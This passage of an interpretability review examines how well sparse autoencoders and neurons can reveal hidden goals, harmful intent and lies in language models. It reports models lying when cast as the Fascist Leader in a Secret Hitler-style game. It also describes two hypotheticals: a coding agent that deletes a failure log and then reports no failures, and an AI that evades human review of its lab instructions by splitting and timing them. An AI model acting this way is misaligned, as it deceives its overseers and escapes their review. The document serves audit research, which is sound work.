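Only the component of the error along w affects this decision, but explained variance counts squared error equally in every direction.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, and the decision depends on just one of them. An SAE that perfectly reconstructs every dimension except that one explains 99.976% of the variance but captures no information about the decision. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained could be missing more than 800 such dimensions.

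In real models, some directions have far more variance than others, which can make the score even more misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few numbers are extremely large on certain tokens, often regardless of the input. As a result, a single direction can account for most of the variance. If its share is s, then

Total unexplained fraction = s × (unexplained fraction along that direction) + (1 − s) × (unexplained fraction elsewhere)

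In Qwen-2.5-7B, s was about 0.999. The SAE reconstructed this direction almost perfectly, so it explained 99.96% of the total variance even though it left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. The problem is milder in some published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's models, the unexplained fraction outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the total fraction.

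Delisle and Tan improved the SAEs by removing the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. This cut the error in the other directions by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Engels and colleagues discarded early tokens, so their figures are probably less distorted. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding just the first token reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

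Fine-tuning is another case where a small change in activations can accompany a large change in behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that a model's activations before and after fine-tuning remain very similar in direction. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, the squared length of their difference is only 2% of the squared length of either one. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained could in principle miss that difference completely. In Chopra's experiments, however, the active latents of an SAE trained on the original model changed substantially after fine-tuning. Such an SAE can therefore detect a change from fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish that it captures the whole change.

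Other comparisons also suggest that explained variance is a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in a small Gemma model and tested how well the effects of their features predicted the model's behaviour. The correlations between unexplained variance and two measures of prediction failure were all between −0.11 and 0.03.

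*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) used SAEs to audit image generators for concepts that developers had tried to erase. SAEs with higher explained variance were slightly worse at recovering the concepts, with a correlation of −0.28. This is partly because the SAEs with the best reconstructions were in shallow layers, where the audits never recovered anything. The correlation was also negative within each type of concept, ranging from −0.36 to −0.11.

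### Traces of fine-tuning

These results don't show whether the error contains information that a safety audit needs. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tested directly whether the error contains one kind of information, namely whether a particular document was part of a model's fine-tuning data. Privacy researchers call an attempt to determine this a membership-inference attack.

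The study split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, then trained a separate detector on each part. In tests on Pythia, a family of open models, detectors performed worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. Detectors also performed better on the error than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model architectures. Simple cues such as document length, word counts and the size of the activation did not explain the result.

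Recognising a training document is a different task from recognising a hidden goal. The detectors also learned from labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have. But hidden goals can also come from fine-tuning, and the study shows that evidence of fine-tuning can be stronger in the part of the activation that a feature-search audit discards.

### Detecting harmful intent from the reconstruction

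In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more direct safety task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as its word count.

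The researchers also prepared 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which differed in kind from the training examples. These came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions. A probe that had learned only superficial cues from the training prompts would do badly on them.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An ordinary linear probe on the full activation scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on new kinds.

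Probes that used the SAE's latents did worse than the ordinary probe. A single latent could not separate even the training prompts well. With about 20 latents, a probe did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

These comparisons don't isolate the reconstruction error, because a probe restricted to 20 latents also leaves out most of what the SAE did capture. Smith and colleagues therefore trained another linear probe on the full reconstruction. It scored only 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe on held-out prompts of familiar kinds, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds. With SAEs further trained on chat data, the gap on the new kinds was 0.039.

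An AUROC of 0.999 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one of every 1,000 such pairs. A drop of 0.048 raises this to about one in 20. The reconstruction still contained most of the information about harmful intent, but it had lost some of what the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts. A developer who tested only familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results with small sets of latents. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. The SAE's dictionary may also represent misleading cues just as well as real ones. The researchers guess that several of these explanations are true.

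The SAEs did help the researchers discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this cue before making the comparison. The ordinary probe might otherwise have relied on it and done worse on new prompts.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets. Smith and colleagues describe its findings as broadly the same as their own, with SAE probes winning only rarely. They also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

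### A lie-detection test with almost no difference

Moustafa, Feser and Mai reached a seemingly different result in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026). They compared probes on the full activations of one layer of Gemma-2-27B with probes on the latents of an SAE for that layer. They trained both on 1,000 examples from a dataset that covers fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lies.

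The table gives AUROC for two kinds of probes. The "transfer" probe is a standard linear probe trained on the 1,000 examples. The "same-test" probe is trained on one half of the test set and scored on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Transfer, activations | Transfer, SAE | Same-test, activations | Same-test, SAE |
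|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE scores are close to the activation scores throughout, so Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the SAE mostly preserves the signal. But the transfer results are weak evidence for this. On three of the four tests, the probes did no better than guessing even with the full activation, so the SAE could hardly have lowered their scores.

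The same-test results are more informative because those probes worked. They suggest that the SAE loses little information about lies when a probe is trained and tested on the same kind of example. Smith and colleagues also found almost no loss under that condition. The gap they found was on unfamiliar prompts, where the ordinary probe still worked nearly perfectly. The lie-detection study has no comparable case, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

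AUROC also leaves out the choice of cut-off, which an auditor has to make. With the default cut-off, the transfer probes caught an average of 45% of the lies using the full activations and 35% using the SAE latents. A better cut-off might remove this difference. The study tested SAEs at only one layer and did no significance tests, so small differences in either direction may be noise.

### Do these experiments measure what is missing?

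The Google DeepMind group gave SAE research a lower priority because of its results and other negative findings. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who expects even approximate interpretability to be useful, objected to part of the reasoning. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the dictionary were complete.

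Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replied that the decision also rested on failures on other tasks, known defects such as missing features and low sensitivity, and a shortage of convincing successes. He added that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He thought a large gap between SAEs and ordinary probes implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

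Marks's objection is convincing for the probes that used a few latents. A probe can do badly with 20 latents because the concept is spread over 200, all of them in the dictionary. An auditor who searches for one latent called "harmful intent" could still miss the concept, but the probe's poor result isn't evidence that the dictionary is incomplete.

The objection doesn't apply to the probe that read the full reconstruction. If the reconstruction were missing nothing, x̂ would equal x and the two probes would get the same score. The 0.048 gap is therefore evidence of lost information, although only for one concept at one layer of one model. Marks himself accepted that poor reconstruction of activations is a limitation of SAEs in particular.

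In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that the negative results mostly concern known concepts, for which researchers can collect labelled examples, while SAEs are best at discovering unknown ones. This matters for audits because an auditor often doesn't know what a hidden goal might be, and an SAE can turn up a possibility that nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

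Even when an SAE leads to discoveries, a developer can't tell from them how much it missed. The researchers could measure the loss in the experiments on harmful intent and fine-tuning documents only because they already had labelled examples.

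## Computations that no single latent represents

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error could lack a latent for the problem an auditor is looking for, because that problem may not correspond to a single direction in activation space. People use the phrase "nonlinear structure" for several such cases. A feature can occupy a plane or a larger space instead of a line. A property may consist entirely of a relation between latents, such as one firing without the other. A process can also span many layers, tokens or steps an agent takes. Much of the research concerns features with several dimensions, which are probably the least serious of these cases for an audit.

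### Features with several dimensions

The days of the week are the standard example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched dictionaries trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of latents with similar directions. In one group, the activations for the seven days lay in calendar order around a circle. The months formed another circle.

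A position on a circle takes two numbers. With Monday as day 0, day d is at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The first number alone can't separate all seven days, because it is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

Engels and colleagues count a group of numbers as a single feature only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently, and dog breeds fail it if only one is active at a time. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle that represents weekdays to answer questions about days. When the researchers asked them which day comes two days after Monday, and then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, the answers changed accordingly. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the layer's whole activation.

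An SAE can still represent such a circle with ordinary latents. A latent that points toward Monday has a value of 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and less on the other days. If its threshold is 0.7, it fires only on Monday. Seven latents like this, one for each day, cover the circle, and an auditor who searches for "Monday" finds the right one.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at curved features for concepts such as temperature, colour and years. The SAEs they analysed all explained more than 85% of the variance, but scattered each feature over many more latents than the feature has dimensions. In the feature for years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. An auditor who looked at only one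 of these latents could easily misread it.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents that each represent part of a concept by measuring which latents fire together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also one they hadn't been looking for, for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate the groups. Bhalla and colleagues still consider their method unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

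Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early" and "very late" shift a day toward its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but phrases like "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by about a minute at most, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

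A dictionary of separate latents is well suited to representing seven separate states, so this is mildly encouraging for feature search. However, weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, argues more generally that features with several dimensions can still add together linearly, and that if they do, most existing methods can adapt with little change. If deception were a feature of this kind, some latents would probably fire on parts of it, though each latent's label might describe only one part.

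### No single correct dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the idea that SAEs find a model's canonical units, meaning one complete list of features that can't be divided further. If they did, any two good dictionaries for the same model would agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some of them added information the smaller one lacked, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained another SAE on the larger one's latent directions. It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which shows that the larger SAE's latents could be divided further.

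Retraining an SAE can also change which latents it learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can function well without learning reproducible features. One explanation, from Bhalla and colleagues, is that many different sets of latents can cover the same curved feature equally well.

A finding of "no latent for deception" therefore applies only to the dictionary that was searched. Searching several dictionaries should help if one of them has a latent that the others lack. But a concept that is a single latent in one dictionary may be a combination of latents in another, as with Einstein, and an auditor who reads latents one at a time will miss combinations.

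### A lie as a relation between two latents

Suppose a dictionary has two perfectly reliable latents. One means "the model takes p to be true" and the other means "the model asserts p", where p is a statement such as "the tests passed". Whenever the model doesn't assert p, it denies it. Half of its 100 answers are lies:

| "Takes p to be true" | "Asserts p" | Number of answers | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
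| Fires | Fires | 25 | Honest |
| Silent | Silent | 25 | Honest |
| Fires | Silent | 25 | Lie |
| Silent | Fires | 25 | Lie |

Each of the two latents fires in 25 of the 50 honest answers and 25 of the 50 lies. The chance of a lie is therefore 50% whether or not a given latent fires, and an auditor who checks them one at a time finds nothing. Checking both together identifies every lie, because the model lies when exactly one of them fires and answers honestly when both or neither do.

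A linear classifier that sees both latents does only somewhat better than one that sees a single latent. Write b and a for the belief and assertion latents, with 1 for firing and 0 for silent. The classifier computes a score

w₁b + w₂a + c

and flags an answer if the score is above zero. The scores of the two honest rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two lying rows. The classifier therefore can't put both lying rows above zero and both honest rows at or below it. At best it gets three rows right. For example, the score a − b − 0.5 catches all 25 false assertions and misses all 25 false denials.

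The model itself could compute the relation with just two units in a later layer, one computing ReLU(b − a) and the other ReLU(a − b), since one of them is above zero exactly when the answer is a lie. A dictionary for that layer might then contain a latent for lying. But training favors this computation only if something useful depends on it. A model that chooses the answer its user would like to hear needs to represent what the user wants, but it may never compare its answer with what it represents as true.

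An auditor could look for the relation directly, but a dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 8.6 billion pairs. Relations can also cross layers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with a total of 425,984 latents across 26 layers, which makes about 91 billion pairs. The study scored only the latents that changed between an original input and an altered one, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. That still leaves between 57 million and 484 million pairs, and an auditor who doesn't know what the problem is may not know which alteration to make.

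Looking for latents that fire together, as Bhalla and colleagues did, doesn't help in this example. All four combinations in the table are equally common, so the two latents are statistically independent and the method has no basis for grouping them. If lies were rare, the latents would nearly always agree and the method would probably group them, but the auditor would still have to notice that the lies are the few cases where the latents disagree.

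A relation between two latents is harder to detect when the latents are unreliable, because an error in either one can change the result. Suppose each latent fires only 90% of the times it should, independently of the other, and never fires when it shouldn't. Suppose also that 10 of 1,000 answers are lies, and that both latents should fire on half of the honest answers and neither should fire on the other half. The rule "exactly one fires" catches 9 of the 10 lies on average, but it also flags about 89 honest answers in which both latents should have fired and only one did.

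### Harm from harmless steps

The two latents in the example fire on the same answer, but a relation can also connect distant parts of a model's work. In a hypothetical case, a coding agent discovers at step 12 that its change broke a test. At step 30 it deletes old log files to save space, including the one that recorded the failure. At step 55 it reports that the remaining logs show no failures. Each step is routine and the final report is literally true, but it misleads the user.

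The SAE tool in AuditBench would suit this case poorly. It filters labels token by token and throws out tokens whose labels don't share a theme, so it never compares step 12 with step 55. Even at a single token, it could discard an odd combination of labels that was the only clue.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that such cases could arise naturally in capable AI systems. Soares was writing about training models not to deceive, but the argument applies equally to searching them for deceptive features. It has four premises:

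1. Deceiving its operators would sometimes help an AI reach its goals. This is a fact about the AI's situation, and it holds whether or not the AI has any particular tendency to deceive.
2. A capable AI has general methods for finding whatever helps, such as looking for patterns in delays, simplifying a problem or translating it into another form.
3. These methods are useful for ordinary work, so developers can't train them away without crippling the AI.
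4. The AI can combine the methods in new ways, and some combinations will find a deceptive plan even though no single step looks deceptive.

It follows that training an AI to avoid recognisably deceptive thoughts doesn't guarantee that it won't deceive.

Soares illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Its training blocks any thought about deceiving the operators. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. This happens because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about that directly and treats the delays as a technical fault. It restates the problem as an abstract graph, a trick it learned from strategy games and network routing, and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first. This gets around human review without the AI having a thought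 that its training would block as deceptive. An auditor reading its latents might see scheduling, laboratory work and graph search.

Soares calls the fictional story "fanciful and unlikely", and the essay contains no experiment. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI would translate its problem into a graph instead of doing something far more mundane. The argument would work just as well with a mundane route if its steps also looked harmless.

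A more serious objection is that models do seem to represent falsehood in a simple form. Engels and colleagues cite work by Marks and Tegmark, which found that a single direction in activation space represents whether a statement is true and that a simple classifier can detect it. If a model also tracks the truth of the sentences it writes itself, then "this sentence is false" is already a single feature, and nobody has to search for the pair in the table. Some of the lie-detection probes described earlier worked well, which suggests that ordinary lies often leave such a signal. But neither the coding agent nor the AI in Soares's story writes a false sentence, so there is no reason to expect a feature for falsehood to fire.

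Models also have latents for concealment. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes, which lets researchers trace how latents in one layer affect those in the next. They found 112 latents related to secrecy. Strongly suppressing the ten most common made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Suppressing just two of them, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", also made it reveal the word in every case, while other pairs from the ten did so in 46% of cases on average.

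This counts against a strong version of Soares's view in which concealment has no recognisable features at all. But the case is very easy, because the prompt itself says that the word must stay hidden. Amplifying the latents also had mixed effects. It made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. The two latents push in the same direction, so an auditor could have found either one without knowing about the other.

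A long plan probably leaves traces in the individual steps, because the model has to keep track of what it is trying to achieve, but those traces may look harmless. The AI in the story is trying to avoid delays, and an auditor has no reason to object to that unless they know what causes the delays.

Soares's argument makes it plausible that a feature search can miss deceptive conduct even with a complete dictionary and accurate labels, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. A search should be better at finding explicit lies, for which models probably have features, than at finding plans that are suspicious only in their overall effect.

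### Neurons as better units

In the autumn of 2026, several studies challenged the original reason for using SAEs, which was that neurons seemed unreadable. Neurons are the units of the MLP, a part of each layer that contains thousands of them. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the model's activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) reported that many neurons "respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs".

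Cammarata disagrees in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using weaker tools on an older model. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

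The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In a test against random text, a language model given a short description of a neuron predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

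Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported a similar result from Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its automatic label, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

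For an audit, neurons have an advantage over SAE latents because they are part of the model. Nobody has to train a dictionary, so a rare feature can't go missing because the training text contained too few examples of it. A full list of neurons also captures what the MLPs contribute without reconstruction error, although it omits what the attention layers add. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

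In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the findings depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. Audits are meant to find unusual behaviour, so the lack of such tests matters more for safety than for a general account of how models work.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If an auditor wanted to check every pair of those neurons, there would be about 98 million pairs per token in the smallest model and 41 billion in the largest.

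Clearer units make the list easier to read but don't reveal which entries belong together. Replacing the two latents in the lying example with perfectly readable neurons would not change the table. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts, but that making the model get the fact wrong usually required changing many of them.

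Finding how units work together requires a separate method, circuit tracing, which follows the influence of one unit on the next through the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents, and then built a tracing system to locate circuits among the neurons (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Tigges and colleagues also traced connections to work out what each neuron does. Tracing can reveal a relation that isn't in any single label, but it usually starts from an output that someone wants to explain. If every step looks harmless, an auditor may not know which output to trace.

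## Latents whose labels hide what they do

An auditor who searches for "deception" may miss a latent in the dictionary that fires whenever the model lies. The search matches the auditor's words against the latents' labels, which a language model usually wrote after reading only a few passages of text.

### How latents get their labels

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the labelling model receives only the passages where a latent fires most strongly. The model then writes a short summary, typically 10 to 20 tokens according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The public website Neuronpedia hosts labels of this kind for many open models.

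A latent's label describes the text in which it fires, but an auditor wants to know what the model is doing, and a good lie doesn't mention deception. In an experiment described below, the model Gemma 2 played a secret fascist and told the other players that it was a Liberal who shared their "commitment to open governance". A latent that fires on false assurances like this one might get a label such as "political promises". A latent labeled "deception" may have got that label from novels and news reports about deception, and may not fire when the model deceives someone.

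A label based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. If a latent fires on many kinds of evasion but most strongly on spy fiction, its label may mention only spies. *SAGE* (2025) makes the related criticism that labels written in a single pass often fail to cover latents that respond to several distinct patterns.

Other labels are too broad or wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One latent responds to the programming language Dart, but its label is about web development instructions, so texts written to fit the label don't activate it. Another fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, but its label is about third-person singular verbs.

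Some latents have no label, so a word search can't return them. Meng and colleagues had to restrict their data to latents with a non-empty label on Neuronpedia.

### How often labels are wrong

Meng and colleagues checked by hand 200 latents chosen at random from a dictionary of about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples shared no clear pattern. The other 45 had one, but the label described it accurately for only 23, or 11.5% of the sample. This was one dictionary at one layer, and good labels seemed more common among its low-numbered latents, so the figure could be quite different elsewhere.

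Automatic tests of labels often give much better results, such as the 90% accuracy that Korznikov and colleagues measured. In one common test, a language model reads a label and some passages with marked tokens, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored runs of this test, covering 500 random latents for the small model GPT-2. In the passages where the latent fired, the software had nearly always put the strongest token in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label and 0.5 for guessing.

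Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and under a different assumption about them the rule scored only 0.880, which was not clearly better than the language models. The models rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases that could have revealed it. In another test without the shortcut, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 given the real labels and 0.013 given shuffled ones. Labels do contain real information, but a high score is weak evidence that a label is right unless it beats the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

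Rare latents are especially hard to check. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test passages will probably contain neither, in which case the test can't show whether the label is correct. Latents for a model's own misconduct may be at least as rare.

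*FADE* (2025) argues that a single score for a label is often misleading and uses four. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) implements them, three measure how the latent responds to text, for example whether passages written from the label activate it. A latent that responds to stories about lying could do well on all three. Only the fourth, faithfulness, measures whether changing the latent's activity changes what the model writes in a way that matches the label.

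### Many latents with one label

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify a latent, because other latents have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured this in a public set of 722 latents from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Human experts had given the latents only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 latents. The experts' notes show that some of these fired mainly in algebra and others in scientific writing or code.

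McCann measures the ambiguity in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n latents share a label, a person who reads it still needs log₂ n bits to tell which latent it refers to. The average over all latents is

Remaining uncertainty = Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the different labels. It comes to 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven latents. The labels therefore supply the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed.

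A search for a label returns every latent that has it, so an auditor can still find a latent that shares its label with others. But an auditor who checks only some of the results may miss it. If a search for "deception" returns 40 latents and the auditor examines only the first five, the informative one will probably not be among them.

The 82.1% figure likely overstates the problem for an audit of one dictionary, because more than half of the repeated labels occurred in more than one layer and the set combines two models. The most common labels were also about grammar, where short descriptions repeat easily. Labels do still repeat within a layer, and ten latents at a single location had the label "she". McCann expects labels written by language models to be worse than the experts' labels but did not measure them.

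The usual tests can't detect when a label is too vague to distinguish similar latents, because they examine each latent separately. McCann proposes giving a judge a latent's label and two texts, one that activates only that latent and one that activates only a similar latent. If the judge can't tell which text the label describes, the label is too vague.

### Lies in the Secret Agenda game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with labels about deception fire when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to two secret teams. Three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the players elect the Fascist Leader president within ten rounds; otherwise, the Liberals win.

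The model reads a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds, in which it is the Fascist Leader. In round six it is a candidate for president, and two other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon liars. The model then writes its speech, and it has lied if it claims to be a Liberal.

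All 38 models tested lied at least once, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The six models that also played a version about snails and slugs all lied at least once in it, so the political theme was not essential. But each model had only 2 to 30 trials, too few to compare the models' rates of lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials, but also that records of just two Grok trials survived. The prompt instructs the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the game doesn't show how often models lie without such encouragement.

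The researchers looked for lies inside a model using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for those whose labels contained words such as "deception" or "manipulation", then checked which of them fired.

| Latent | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent in most examples |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent in most examples |
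| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent in most examples |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

An auditor who relied on the four silent latents would have missed most of these lies. The result is hard to interpret further, because DeLeeuw and colleagues give no firing rates and don't compare the lies with honest speeches. The game is about secret roles, so the "secrecy" latent might have fired just as reliably if the model had told the truth. The four silent latents may fire only on text about deception, or they may represent deception but often fail to fire. The lies may also have activated other latents, with labels that nobody searched for.

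The same four latents did not activate on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its manager. In this test, Gemma only processed text containing GPT-4's lies.

### Attempts to stop the lies by steering

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's activity while the model writes. They used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and the snail version of the game. They adjusted more than 100 latents, including ones with labels about deception, lying and identity, but Llama kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning the latent "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" fully down or fully up made no difference. Steering did work on simpler subjects. For example, turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

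There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together sometimes prevented the lie but made the model's writing much less coherent. Strengthening "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. Strengthening "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Because that last label is about grammar, a filter like the one in AuditBench would probably have discarded the latent before an auditor saw it.

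Failed steering doesn't prove that the dictionary has no latent for lying. A latent can fire on every lie without causing any of them, and such a latent would be enough for an audit. Steering can also fail because later layers get the same information from other latents or from the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found that detecting and controlling deception can require different information. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes on the last prompt token could barely predict whether the model would deceive uninstructed (accuracy 0.53), yet directions taken from that token were the best for producing or suppressing deception. Probes generally worked best on the answer's tokens.

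Two other studies had more success with steering. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) also steered Llama 3.3 70B with latents from Goodfire, including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". It adjusted two to four deception and role-play latents at a time and tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them strengthened. These latents evidently affect what the model writes, although a wrong answer on TruthfulQA is not necessarily a lie.

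Lim and colleagues made a model reveal a secret word by suppressing latents with labels about secrecy. They found these latents by starting from words like "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and tracing which latents those words influenced. Labels are most likely to help when the text itself mentions concealment, as it did here. In the Secret Agenda game, by contrast, the model lied by claiming to be a Liberal or a snail, and neither claim mentions concealment.

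### Comparing latents without reading their labels

An auditor can avoid labels by comparing how active each latent is in two sets of examples, one with the bad behaviour and one without. For latent i, the difference is

dᵢ = (average of zᵢ with the behaviour) − (average of zᵢ without it)

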